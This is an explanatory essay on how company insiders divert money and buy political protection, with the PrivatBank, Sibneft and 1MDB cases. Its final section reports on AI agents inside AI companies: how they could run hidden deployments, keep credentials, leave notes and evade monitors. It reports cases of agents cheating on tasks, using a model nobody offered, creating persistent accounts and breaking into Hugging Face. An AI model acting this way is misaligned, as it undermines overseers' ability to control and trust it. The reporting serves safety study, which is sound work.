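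Johnson and colleagues also describe a German case in which no assets left the firm. Volkswagen, which owned 75 percent of Audi, bought out a small Audi shareholder at 145 marks a share and two weeks later paid a bank 220 marks a share for a much larger stake. The German Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint on the grounds that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty.

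Johnson and colleagues chose these cases because legal scholars regarded them as typical, but a few cases cannot show how often insiders win. They also date from before 2000, and company law in these countries has changed since. In Marcilli, the court never established whether the complaints were true. The lenient approach has a reasonable defence, because companies in a group do help each other, and judges who repriced every internal sale would be slow and often wrong. But British and American courts largely avoid this problem by requiring the insider, who knows how the price was set, to produce an independent valuation or the approval of independent directors.

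### What a favourable ruling is worth

Until a court rules, the founder holds money that somebody else may be entitled to. A bank may hesitate to lend against the foundry, and a buyer will want a discount for the risk of a lawsuit. If the court rules in her favour, the money is legally hers, and she can show the judgment to a banker who asks where it came from.

Even if a higher court later reverses the insider's win, she has gained time. Over several years, she can dissolve companies and move assets, and the other side may run out of money.

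A ruling at home can also undermine a claim abroad, which may be its most valuable effect for an insider who has moved the money there. English judges, for example, will generally not let the parties reargue a point that a competent foreign court has finally decided between them, unless one of them obtained the decision by fraud. A foreign judge may also pause a case until the courts at home have finished.

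### PrivatBank's loans

The PrivatBank case tested much of this over nine years and involved several billion dollars. Igor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov owned virtually all of PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, and held two of the three seats on its supervisory board. Owners with nearly all of a bank's shares can still have a reason to steal from it, even though the cost-of-theft model might seem to imply that they would only be stealing from themselves. Most of the money in a bank belongs to depositors, and if the bank fails, the owners lose only their shares.

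The London case concerned loans from November 2013 to September 2014. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Kolomoisky (Appellant) v JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank and another (Respondents)* (2026), the bank accused the two men of making it lend, through sham agreements, to companies they controlled, and of using the money to fund their other businesses. Borrowers sent supposed suppliers advance payments, which the suppliers did not return. Euromaidan Press' *London orders PrivatBank oligarchs to pay Ukraine $3bn for largest bank fraud* (2025) reports that more than 50 secretly controlled shell companies borrowed from the bank.

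New loans concealed the old ones. Suppose Company C borrows 100 million dollars from the bank and sends it to one of the owners' businesses. A year later, Company D borrows 110 million from the bank and sends it through intermediaries to pay off C's loan with interest. The bank's books show that C repaid and that D owes 110 million. But C's loan was repaid with the bank's own money, so the bank has not recovered the original 100 million.

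Ukraine's central bank eventually audited the loans and found that more than 70 percent of the bank's assets were loans to related parties. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that Bogolyubov, who chaired the audited bank, responded by voting to reappoint the managers and calling their performance satisfactory. The London judge later treated his lack of surprise as evidence that he had known.

Ukraine's government decided on 18 December 2016 to nationalise PrivatBank and signed the purchase three days later. Rebuilding the bank's capital cost taxpayers billions, according to Euromaidan Press. Kroll, an investigations firm hired by the authorities, estimated that the bank had lost at least 5.5 billion dollars to fraud before nationalisation, according to *ПриватБанк окончательно выиграл в британских судах дело на $3 млрд* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet Центр журналистских расследований. The bank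 sued in London for much less, partly because its claim covered less than a year of lending.

### The owners win in London and Kyiv

The bank, now owned by the state, sued the two men and six companies in London in December 2017. On 19 December, a judge who had heard only the bank's side froze up to 2.6 billion dollars of each defendant's assets worldwide. The order also required them to disclose every asset worth more than 25,000 pounds (High Court, 2018).

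A year later, the owners won. Another judge, Mr Justice Fancourt, ruled that the English courts had no jurisdiction and discharged the freezing order, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Jurisdiction declined and freezing orders set aside* (2018). The bank had also sued English companies that had little money, and Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) reports that Fancourt concluded it had done so to bring the owners before an English court. He treated as evidence of this motive the advantages that London offers a victim, including worldwide freezing orders, extensive disclosure of documents and cross-examination of witnesses.

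The bank appealed, but before the appeal judges ruled, Kolomoisky also won in the Kyiv District Administrative Court, which found on 18 April 2019 that the nationalisation was illegal. The court did not decide whether the two men had taken the money, but its ruling threatened the London case because the bank was the claimant there. If Kolomoisky had regained control of PrivatBank, he could have told its lawyers to drop the claim against him.

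It is unclear whether the Kyiv judges were captured or merely wrong. Ukrainian anti-corruption investigators accused the court's president and several of its judges of running a criminal organisation, and parliament dissolved the court in December 2022. These accusations concern the court's general conduct and do not establish that anyone paid for the PrivatBank ruling. The ruling did not last. Parliament barred the return of nationalised banks to their former owners in 2020, and higher Ukrainian courts ruled against Kolomoisky in 2023 and 2025.

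### The owners lose in London

In October 2019, three appeal judges in London reversed Fancourt's decision. They found that the bank had a "good arguable case" for the full amount and kept the freezing order in place until after the trial, as PrivatBank (2019) announced. They also had to consider whether London should defer to related cases elsewhere. In April 2020, the UK Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute over jurisdiction, according to GAVC Law's *PrivatBank v Kolomoisky and Boholiubov* (2019).

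The trial judge, Mr Justice Trower, found both men liable on 30 July 2025. He concluded that they had misappropriated almost 2 billion dollars through "a highly complex loan recycling scheme", as quoted by the bank's law firm, Hogan Lovells (2025). Neither man gave evidence, and Trower drew inferences against them from their silence. They had claimed that the nationalisation resulted from a political campaign against them, but dropped the claim after the trial began. This was arguably the closest of their London arguments to the case Kolomoisky had won in Kyiv.

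The owners argued to the end that the loans had been repaid. In the example above, the bank's books show C's loan as repaid, so the owners would say that the bank lost nothing on C and that any loss on D was a separate matter. A court that looked only at the books might have agreed. Trower held that under Ukrainian law, which governed the claim, the bank suffered its loss when it paid out each loan, and that repaying a loan with money from a further fraud on the same bank did not cancel that loss.

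In November 2025, Trower (2025) set the amount the two owners owed in *JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank-v-Kolomoisky and others*. He started from 1.91 billion dollars and deducted the real value of assets, including petrol stations and aircraft, that the owners had transferred to the bank at inflated values, supposedly to settle debts. The final principal of 1.76 billion implies that the assets were worth only about 150 million. He added 1.19 billion in interest and ordered 76.4 million pounds on account of the bank's legal costs, according to Ukrinform's *UK court orders Kolomoisky, Bogolyubov to pay PrivatBank over $3B* (2025).

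The Court of Appeal dismissed the two owners' appeals on 22 May 2026. Both men then asked the UK Supreme Court for permission to appeal, partly on the question of whether a second misappropriation could repay the first. The Supreme Court refused them permission on 29 October 2026, which ended the English appeals.

### What the bank has collected

The two men had until 24 November 2025 to pay. By then they had paid none of the damages or interest and had left most of the legal costs unpaid, according to PrivatBank's *Former owners fail to pay over US$3 billion under High Court judgment* (2025). A year later, the bank was still enforcing the judgment and had announced no large recovery.

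The bank has gained access to some accounts in England. Trower had let Bogolyubov set money aside for lawyers, living expenses and the cost of complying with court orders, so that he could afford to appeal. When the appeal failed, the bank became entitled to what was left. Solicitors Journal's *Privatbank v Kolomoisky* (2026) reports that Bogolyubov asked to pay more than 950,000 pounds of earlier legal bills first, and Trower refused. The accounts could have covered only a small part of the debt. The allowances for lawyers and compliance came to roughly 31 million pounds, a little over 1 percent of the award, and he had probably spent some of that before the appeal failed.

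Most of the money is harder to reach. Bogolyubov's lawyers counted 306 foreign companies that held assets for him. The freezing order required him to keep them in existence, and his lawyers asked for 12 million pounds to do so, including fees for registered offices, directors and nominee shareholders. The sum seemed extravagant to Trower, but he allowed it because unpaid agents might have stopped supplying information about the assets. In effect, Bogolyubov could spend money he owed the bank on the structure that made him hard to pursue.

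The freezing order gives the bank only limited protection. It does not reserve the frozen assets for the bank, so other creditors can claim them first. Bogolyubov said he owed one businessman more than $100 million, and his former wife was also claiming substantial sums. Trower accepted that fictitious creditors might appear as well. He found evidence that the men had not disclosed all their interests, but he did not find them in contempt of court, which requires a higher standard of proof. The men had so far persuaded courts in Cyprus and Switzerland, two countries that matter a great deal for enforcement, not to recognise the order.

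Kolomoisky's lawyers cost him about 110 million pounds and Bogolyubov's cost at most 27 million, together about 180 million dollars, or a tenth of the principal. The interest award works out at roughly 6 percent a year without compounding, so delay gains the owners little if they eventually pay everything. But if the bank never collects most of the award, nine years of litigation will have cost them far less than they avoided paying.

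### Weak courts at home, strong courts abroad

In the 1990s, many economists expected that people who had acquired firms in the former Soviet bloc, even by dubious means, would soon demand good courts to protect their property. *After the Big Bang?* (Hoff and Stiglitz 2004) explains why they might not. An owner can build up a firm or strip it, and the more profitable choice depends on the courts she expects. Once she has stripped the firm, good courts threaten her. The numbers below are illustrative.

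| What the owner ends up with | Weak courts | Strong courts |
|---|---|---|
| She builds up the firm | 50 | 100 |
| She strips it | 60 | 30 |

All owners would do best if they built up their firms under strong courts. But an owner who expects weak courts will strip her firm, because she would then get 60 from stripping it and only 50 from building it up. Once she has stripped it, she will oppose reform, which would cut her 60 to 30. If enough owners expect weak courts, their opposition to reform helps keep the courts weak.

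In *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, Sonin (2003) argues that the rich may prefer public courts that protect property badly. Under such courts, people have to pay for their own protection, and the rich can afford more of it and can also use it to take from others. Strong public courts would remove this advantage. This reasoning applies even to owners who have not stripped anything.

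Neither argument covers what happens after the money leaves the country. An insider with a London flat and a Swiss bank account wants to keep them, so she wants judges in Britain and Switzerland who respect ownership. The political scientist Nikhil Kalyanpur has studied oligarchs who take their disputes to courts in London and New York. If they can use good courts abroad, they have even less reason to demand them at home.

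The PrivatBank case only partly supports this account. The owners won in Kyiv and kept assets in countries with sound courts. But when they were sued in London, they argued that the court had no jurisdiction. An insider seems to want a foreign court that will enforce her rights against others but that her victims cannot use against her.

She often gets this because suing her is expensive and she controls the company that holds the claim. Nationalisation removed both protections in PrivatBank's case by giving the bank an owner that wanted to sue and could pay a legal bill of more than 110 million pounds. The pump maker's minority shareholders could not spend anything like that to recover 2 million dollars, so a strong foreign court threatens the founder less than it threatened Kolomoisky. Kalyanpur also points out that governments, including authoritarian ones, can use foreign courts to pursue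 insiders who have fallen out with them. For an insider who keeps her wealth in London, good relations with the government at home may therefore matter more than the quality of her home country's courts.

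## Political protection from investigation and prosecution

Even if a civil court lets the founder keep her 2 million dollars, a prosecutor can still charge her with fraud. The pump maker's minority shareholders can bring a civil claim themselves, but in most countries they can only ask for a criminal case, because officials decide whom to prosecute. A protector is a politician or senior official who uses his power over those officials, through their superiors, budgets or careers, to benefit an insider.

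### What a protector can do at each stage

Protecting an insider is easiest before an inquiry opens. A complaint about the price of castings, for example, goes to a police department or regulator that already has more complaints than it can handle. The protector needs only one supervisor to give it low priority, and outsiders can't easily tell this from an ordinary backlog.

Once investigators have opened a file, the protector can transfer them, give the file to a friendlier department or replace the chief prosecutor. These steps are more visible than preventing an investigation, and an official who loses his job mid-case may tell journalists what he knows. The new prosecutor can then announce that he found no offence. The founder could show that announcement to her bankers, but in many countries it does not bind the next prosecutor, whereas an acquittal usually ends the matter. If she expects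 her protector to lose office, she might do better to be acquitted after a badly prepared prosecution than to have the case dropped.

Regulators can impose fines and withdraw licences, but they can't imprison anyone. A protector can get them to settle for a small fine, or not to enforce a new rule against one firm. If a court convicts the founder, the protector may still be able to arrange a pardon or a shorter sentence.

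Protection can also come from abroad. A government that hosts a fugitive can refuse to extradite her, and in many countries a minister makes the final decision even after a court has approved the extradition. The home government may also never ask for her extradition. A foreign bank will often release account records to a prosecutor only on an official request, so a protector at home can keep an offshore account secret by making sure that nobody sends one.

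### What the insider pays

Insiders give politicians money, votes and services in exchange for protection. A large employer can deliver votes by hiring before an election, and Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues found that politically connected firms in France adjust employment to the electoral calendar. Services include giving the politician's son a job, or holding the politician's house in the founder's name. These services are hard to trace, and they give each side something to reveal about the other.

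Money is also normally hard to trace, but a leak made some Russian payments visible. *Corruption in Procurement and the Political Cycle in Tunneling* (Mironov and Zhuravskaya, 2016) uses bank-transfer records to examine whether money left Russian firms around regional elections. An earlier draft, *Corruption in Procurement and Shadow Campaign Financing* (Mironov and Zhuravskaya, 2013), describes the data, which cover 513 million transfers among 1.7 million firms and other entities between 1999 and 2004 and apparently came from Russia's central bank.

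The researchers looked for "fly-by-night" firms, which took in money from real businesses but paid almost no tax. Russian companies used them to obtain untraceable cash. The pump maker's founder, for example, could have the company pay $30,000 to a marketing consultancy with no staff, then get the money back in cash. The researchers then tracked each large firm's weekly payments to fly-by-night firms.

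Firms that earned revenue from government contracts paid more to fly-by-night firms around elections, but other firms did not. The contractors' payments to legitimate businesses did not rise around elections, and their payments to fly-by-night firms did not rise around made-up election dates. The draft estimates the increase at about 30,000 dollars for an average contractor, and the total at about 2.5 million dollars for an average regional campaign.

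The construction company Inteko paid far more. Its owner, Yelena Baturina, was married to Moscow's mayor, Yury Luzhkov. Inteko sent 10.3 million dollars to fly-by-night firms in the five months around the mayoral election of December 2003 and the presidential election of March 2004, and a total of 1.1 million dollars in the five months before that period and the five months after it.

Mironov and Zhuravskaya conclude that the cash went to politicians in exchange for contracts. This is probably right, although the bank records trace the cash only as far as the fly-by-night firm, and the payment to politicians is inferred from the timing. Political connections alone do not explain the contracts. Firms in districts with weaker tax inspectors could extract cash more easily for reasons unrelated to their connections, and the draft reports that this extra cash also won them more contracts.

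The study has data on contracts but not on prosecutions, so it is better evidence of how firms paid politicians than of whether they bought immunity. But a politician who has taken illegal cash from a firm has a good reason to stop the police from examining its accounts. Outside shareholders also bear most of the cost, which comes to 21,000 of the 30,000 dollars if the pump maker supplies the money.

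### Chinese firms that new rules did not reach

In the spring and summer of 2000, China's securities regulator announced three rules to protect minority shareholders. The first barred shareholders from voting on deals in which they had an interest, so the founder could not have voted on the foundry's contract. The second banned listed firms from guaranteeing their controlling shareholders' loans, and the third tightened the rules on transferring assets to related parties.

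Berkman, Cole and Fu (2010), in *Political Connections and Minority-Shareholder Protection*, studied how the share prices of 887 firms reacted. For each firm, they divided the total value of its potentially harmful deals with its large shareholders and their companies in 1999 by the firm's market value. The average was 5.6 percent. If investors believed that the regulator would enforce the rules, the firms with the most such deals had the most to gain.

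Over the three announcements, firms in the top third by number of harmful deals outperformed those in the bottom third by more than 10 percentage points. The difference was 18.2 points among privately controlled firms and smaller among firms controlled by commercially run state companies. There was no significant difference among firms controlled by government bodies, which suggests that investors did not expect one part of the state to punish another.

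They seem to have been right. Between 1999 and 2001, harmful deals grew relative to market value at 55.5 percent of the firms under government bodies, compared with fewer than 45 percent in each of the other two groups.

There are other possible explanations. Officials who run a firm do not receive its dividends, so they may have been stealing less to begin with. The government-controlled firms did have the lowest average level of harmful deals in 1999. The measure is also rough, because more than 70 percent of the value it counts as potentially harmful came from ordinary purchases and sales of goods, some presumably at fair prices.

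A political connection can also encourage theft even when no politician interferes in an investigation. Qian, Pan and Yeung (2010), in *Expropriation of Minority Shareholders in Politically Connected Firms*, found much worse expropriation in connected firms, but rejected the explanation that insiders who steal had sought out protectors. They argue that insiders at connected firms worried less about punishment by the capital market. An insider who does not need new money from shareholders has less reason to treat them well.

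### When the tax inspector stops looking away

Desai, Dyck and Zingales (2005), in *Theft and Taxes*, start from the observation that the state has a claim on every company's profits, much as a minority shareholder does. An invoice that hides profit from the other shareholders usually hides it from the tax authority too. They therefore add a profit tax at rate *t*, and tax enforcement of strength *e*, to the same cost-of-theft model. In the notation used earlier, the insider now diverts

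*s* = (1 − *a*(1 − *t*))/(*k* + *e*)

A higher tax rate makes theft more attractive, because the founder keeps less of each honestly reported dollar. Enforcement makes theft riskier, because the inspector is one more person who might catch her. The table applies the formula to the pump maker, with *a* at 0.3 and *k* at 3.5.

| Annual profit of 10 million dollars | No tax | 30% tax, no enforcement | 30% tax, *e* = 1 |
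|---|---|---|---|
| Founder diverts | 2.00 million | 2.26 million | 1.76 million |
| State collects | 0 | 2.32 million | 2.47 million |
| Outside shareholders receive | 5.60 million | 3.79 million | 4.04 million |

With enforcement, the outside shareholders do better even though the firm pays more tax, because the state takes only 30 percent of each dollar the founder no longer diverts, whereas she took all of it.

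The table also shows roughly what protection is worth to the founder. If an inspector agrees not to investigate, the pump maker moves from the last column to the middle one. The founder then gains about $200,000 a year after her costs and risks, so she should be willing to pay him up to that amount. The other shareholders and the state together lose about $400,000.

Russia provided a test when Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and tightened tax enforcement without at first changing tax rates. According to Desai and colleagues, the oil company Sibneft's production subsidiary had been selling oil for $2.20 a barrel, when the average export price after costs and excise taxes was $13.50. Most of Sibneft's exports went through a trading company that played the same role as the foundry and was associated with Roman Abramovich, who reportedly controlled Sibneft.

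The tax police raided both companies in August 2000. Sibneft's effective tax rate then rose from 2.6 to 10.4 percent. Sibneft stopped selling through the trading company and bought two other intermediaries for $1,800 worth of shares. Those two had reported profits of $300 million in 2000. Sibneft also paid its first dividends, which came to almost $1 billion in 2001.

Evidence from one company is limited, so the study also examined Russian firms with both voting and non-voting shares. Investors pay extra for voting shares partly because control allows theft, so a smaller premium suggests less theft. Among firms with usable prices before and after the crackdown, the premium fell by 7.8 percentage points on average. It fell by 13.7 points in oil and other extractive industries, the crackdown's main targets, and by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points elsewhere.

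The sample is small, because only 59 firms traded enough to be included, but a general improvement in Russian business would not explain why the fall was so concentrated. There is decent evidence that theft from shareholders became less profitable because inspectors stopped ignoring violations.

### The protector can also seize

The Russian state soon used its tax powers differently, against the oil company Yukos. In December 2000, Yukos had announced that it, too, would move exports away from traders tied to its controlling shareholders. The authorities arrested its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in October 2003. Tax claims then ruined the company, and its main production unit passed to the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky and the minority shareholders lost their money. Abramovich remained on good terms with the Kremlin, and in 2005 he sold control of Sibneft to state-owned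 Gazprom for about $13 billion.

In *The Limits of Financial Globalization* (2005), the economist René Stulz describes "twin agency problems". Insiders can take from outside investors, and the people who run the state can take from both, through seizure, punitive taxes or demands for bribes. Stulz argues that the first problem forces insiders to keep a large stake in their own firms, since outsiders will not trust an insider who has little to lose. Holding that stake leaves more of the insiders' wealth where the state can reach it.

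An insider who relies on a political protector is also vulnerable to him. A protector with the power to stop a tax inspection can probably also order one, and he may know more than anyone else about what the insider took, because he helped her hide it. She cannot sue him if he breaks his promise to protect her, and he can ask for more money next year.

So the protection a founder buys is only temporary. In London court testimony cited by Mironov and Zhuravskaya, Abramovich said that he and another tycoon, Boris Berezovsky, spent 50 million dollars to support Putin's campaign in 2000. The tax police raided Sibneft within months of the election, and Berezovsky left Russia for good the same year.

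Protection can also end when the protector loses power. Luzhkov lost his post as mayor in 2010, and Baturina sold Inteko a year later. In China, firms that had built ties to the rising politician Bo Xilai lost substantial market value when the Communist Party purged him in 2012.

This risk gives the founder a reason to move money abroad even while nobody is investigating her. Suppose her protection has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, and she would lose everything she keeps at home when it ends. Her protection then has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. If she cares about how much she will have after ten years, she should be willing to give up as much as 65 percent of the money to put the rest beyond the state's reach. PrivatBank's owners, for instance, lost the bank to the state in three days but kept their foreign holdings for years.

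To stay out of prison, she would also need another country to live in, and another government willing to leave her alone.

### 1MDB

Najib Razak set up the state investment fund 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009, soon after he became Malaysia's prime minister. Its real owners were the country's taxpayers. US prosecutors accuse the financier Low Taek Jho, known as Jho Low, of planning the scheme to steal the fund's money. He and two Goldman Sachs bankers allegedly took at least $4.5 billion, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil edition (2026).

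By July 2015, a task force that included the attorney general, Abdul Gani Patail, was investigating the fund. Newspapers had reported that almost 700 million dollars had reached Najib's personal accounts. On 28 July, the government replaced Gani, citing his health, and Najib dismissed his deputy prime minister, who had criticised how the affair was handled. In January 2016, the new attorney general, Mohamed Apandi Ali, said Najib had committed no offence. He described 681 million dollars in the accounts as a gift from the Saudi royal family and told the anti-corruption commission to close its files.

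This protected Najib at home for more than two years, but he had no power over foreign prosecutors. The US Justice Department sued in 2016 to seize more than a billion dollars in assets. Low sought protection there too. Malaysiakini recounts that a US jury later convicted the musician Pras Michel of conspiring with Low and a Chinese official to lobby for an end to the American investigations.

In May 2018, Najib's coalition lost a national election for the first time since independence. Within days, the new government barred him from leaving the country. Apandi's announcement did not bind prosecutors, and they charged Najib in July.

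A judge first convicted Najib in 2020, over money from SRC International, a former 1MDB subsidiary, and he went to prison in August 2022 after his last appeal failed. In December 2025, another judge convicted him in the main 1MDB case, sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him 11.4 billion ringgit, almost 3 billion dollars (Berita Harian, *Mahkamah M’sia tolak permohonan Najib tangguh hukuman penjara 15 tahun kes 1MDB*, 2026). Najib is appealing, and on 2 December 2026 the Court of Appeal gave him another 90 days to file his petition (Free Malaysia Today, *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB*, 2026). In New York, one of the Goldman Sachs bankers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other.

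Low has avoided trial. Malaysian police have said he was in Macau, and Chinese officials have denied sheltering him. In 2024, he settled a US civil case over assets worth about $100 million, and he has since applied for an American pardon. He was not among the 11 people Donald Trump pardoned for Independence Day in July 2026.

A pardon would protect Low only from American federal prosecutors. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government would pursue Low regardless (South China Morning Post, *Anwar vows Malaysia to pursue Jho Low over 1MDB despite potential US*, 2026). Singapore's arrest warrants remain in force, and its authorities hold assets worth about 78 million dollars tied to Low and his family (South China Morning Post, *Singapore says Jho Low arrest warrants still in force despite US clemency*, 2026).

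Malaysia has recovered more money than PrivatBank has. By July 2026, it had recovered 31.3 billion ringgit, about 8 billion dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia denies report that fugitive financier Jho Low entered country for 1MDB* (2026). Part of this came from companies that had worked with the 1MDB fund, including Goldman Sachs, which agreed in 2020 to pay 2.5 billion dollars in cash. Malaysia still owed 20.1 billion ringgit of 1MDB's total obligations of 51.4 billion.

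### Protection that outlasts a government

Some protection survives a change of government. An acquittal or an expired time limit usually binds later prosecutors, however the insider obtained it, so a protector who delays an inquiry until the time limit expires can protect the insider permanently. An institution may also have protection that doesn't depend on one friendly official, as did the Chinese government bodies that Berkman and colleagues studied. Investors had little reason to expect the regulator to treat these bodies differently after the next reshuffle of officials.

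A protector's allies may also return to power. Najib's party joined a new governing coalition in late 2022, a few months after he went to prison. In early 2024, Malaysia's pardons board, which the king chairs, halved his 12-year SRC sentence and cut the fine from 210 million to 50 million ringgit. Berita Harian's *Najib kekal dalam penjara, belum bayar denda $15.7j* (2026) reports that he had not paid the reduced fine as of November 2026.

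But this help has not freed Najib. His main 1MDB conviction came while his party was in government. CNA's *Malaysia court denies ex-PM Najib Razak's request to suspend 15-year jail sentence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court refused to suspend his sentence in that case, although a royal pardon in a separate case had raised expectations of house arrest. The king also has his own role in pardons, so it is unclear how much of the leniency came from Najib's party.

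"Rented" therefore describes the protection of a private insider with a friend in office better than that of a state body or an insider who has already been acquitted. Even formal clemency may be open to challenge. The Malaysian Bar, which represents the country's lawyers, wants a judge to review the cut in Najib's SRC sentence. The Court of Appeal will decide on 7 January 2027 whether the challenge can go ahead, according to The Star's *Jan 7 set for decision on Malaysian Bar's appeal over Najib's sentence* (2026).

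## AI agents inside a firm: compute and credentials already within reach

The pump maker's founder needs false invoices, shell companies and friendly officials because she can't safely enjoy 2 million dollars while it sits in the company's account. An AI agent that works inside a company may not have this problem, because compute is useful where it is and the agent often already has permission to use some of it.

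A night-shift worker who runs his own jobs on the foundry's machines is in a similar position. He has a key to the building and knows how to start the furnace, so he doesn't need an invoice or a haven. He takes only machine time. The foundry might still catch him by checking its electricity meter, but the meter would not help against the founder.

### Why an agent might stay

A pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the danger of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself to machines elsewhere, from that of a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which it keeps running on the company's own machines. Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, also lists the two separately.

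To leave the company, an agent must first obtain its weights. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), so an agent with one employee's permissions would have needed to persuade someone else to approve. It would then have needed machines to run on. An agent that stays can avoid both steps if it can send requests to a copy of the model that the company already runs.

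Employees often give an AI agent much of the rest of what it needs. 80,000 Hours reports that most people at tech companies who use AI agents let them act without asking for approval, and that such an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. For a researcher at an AI company, those permissions usually include starting jobs on cloud machines.

An agent that stays also gets access to whatever the company buys or builds next. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) describes how a hidden group of agents might recruit newer and more capable models as the company trains them, and weaken the systems meant to detect the group. This is speculation, but it suggests that an agent with long-term aims could lose a good deal by leaving. It would take some of the company's resources with it, but if it stayed it might gain control of what produces them (the apples and the grove in Atanasov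 and colleagues' comparison).

An agent can also seek more compute just to finish its task, without aiming to gain power. Companies usually limit how much compute an agent may use on a task, but they also train it to finish the task. 80,000 Hours recounts a case in which a user told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Claude noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that instead, though the user had not offered it.

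### What it would need to run unnoticed

An agent with a side project needs to use compute without anyone noticing. Suppose an employee may use 1,000 chips and on most days uses between 600 and 800. A side job on 10 chips would be too small to stand out from the daily variation, but one on 300 would exceed the limit on a busy day, and the employee would wonder why her own work was delayed.

In early 2026, agents could take roughly as much compute as their user could reach, according to 80,000 Hours. At Anthropic, they might have used enough without anyone watching to run about one copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at the time. An agent would have needed other people's permissions to get much more compute than that.

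A company normally grants an agent access for a task, and the access should lapse when the task ends. To keep operating after that, the agent would also need a login that stays valid or the power to issue new ones. It could create an account for itself. That account would have no employee as its owner to notice strange activity, but auditors who checked which employee owned each account would find it.

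Each run is short, and whatever an agent works out is lost when the run ends unless it leaves notes that a later agent can find. Agents working at the same time need to exchange messages to divide up the work and avoid breaking one another's tools. But all these notes and messages are also evidence, and an overseer who finds where agents exchange them can read them all.

The agent's activity has to look ordinary in the company's logs, bills and network records. If somebody investigates, the transcripts, command histories and credentials have to agree with one another. David Rein, a METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, estimated that the company would catch a rogue Claude model within days, or at most weeks, if the model tried to do anything substantial.

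If monitors have the same chance of flagging each suspicious action, whatever happened before, a longer project is harder to hide because it gives them more such actions to flag.

| Suspicious actions | Chance of at least one flag, if monitors flag 1 in 100 | If monitors flag 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

However, an agent that finds an unmonitored part of the network can act there a thousand times without increasing its risk of detection. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section about one case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Even where activity is monitored, a flag has no effect unless somebody acts on it.

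### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied how far AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could get with the compute and credentials within their reach. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and described how employees used and monitored agents. METR published its findings on the agents' means, motive and opportunity in May.

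The evidence on means was mixed. Where agents could easily check their progress, such as when looking for software flaws or rewriting an existing program, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal Anthropic models scored close to chance at telling them apart. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four attempts.

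As for motive, METR found a great deal of cheating by AI agents. At least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks involved cheating, according to a summary by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts once the task was hard enough. METR also considered what companies' training methods rewarded and incidents the companies had reported to it privately, but it still knew of no real bid by an agent for long-term power.

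How long a rogue deployment is likely to last depends partly on why the agent took the compute. An agent that takes extra compute to finish a job has little reason to keep it afterwards, but one that wants power would try to keep it.

The opportunity depended on monitoring, which had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But nobody was reading his notes, and METR thinks monitors that saw them would have caught him almost immediately. Unlike the founder, who can plan her invoices in her head, the most capable models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them out, so a monitor could usually read their plans.

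METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The conclusion seems reasonable for that period, though the most detailed evidence on monitoring came from one company. METR also acknowledges how much it depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could withdraw without explanation before it approved the release of its information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without readers knowing. Companies could remove non-public details about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant. To preserve working relationships, METR sometimes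 left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

That summer, agents at OpenAI obtained lasting credentials, coordinated on a large scale and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a program and must use a particular flaw in it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in isolated environments and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never intended to release it.

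According to an account OpenAI published in August 2026, the company had given its agents shared credentials for an internal service that supplies the software packages they sometimes need. In May, agents in training began to leave notes for one another in the service. One agent, looking for a missing file, wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The credentials that let the agents fetch software also let them leave messages, so they did not have to break into anything.

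By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the activity continued.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the package service, and one of them created a persistent account (OpenAI's timeline lists two). This gave the agents a credential that could outlast the runs in which they obtained it. They kept control of the service until 4 July and shared commands and further credentials through their notes.

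A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, perhaps because odd network traffic is normal in a hacking test. The founder's protector would have had to pressure a supervisor to let a complaint pass without action.

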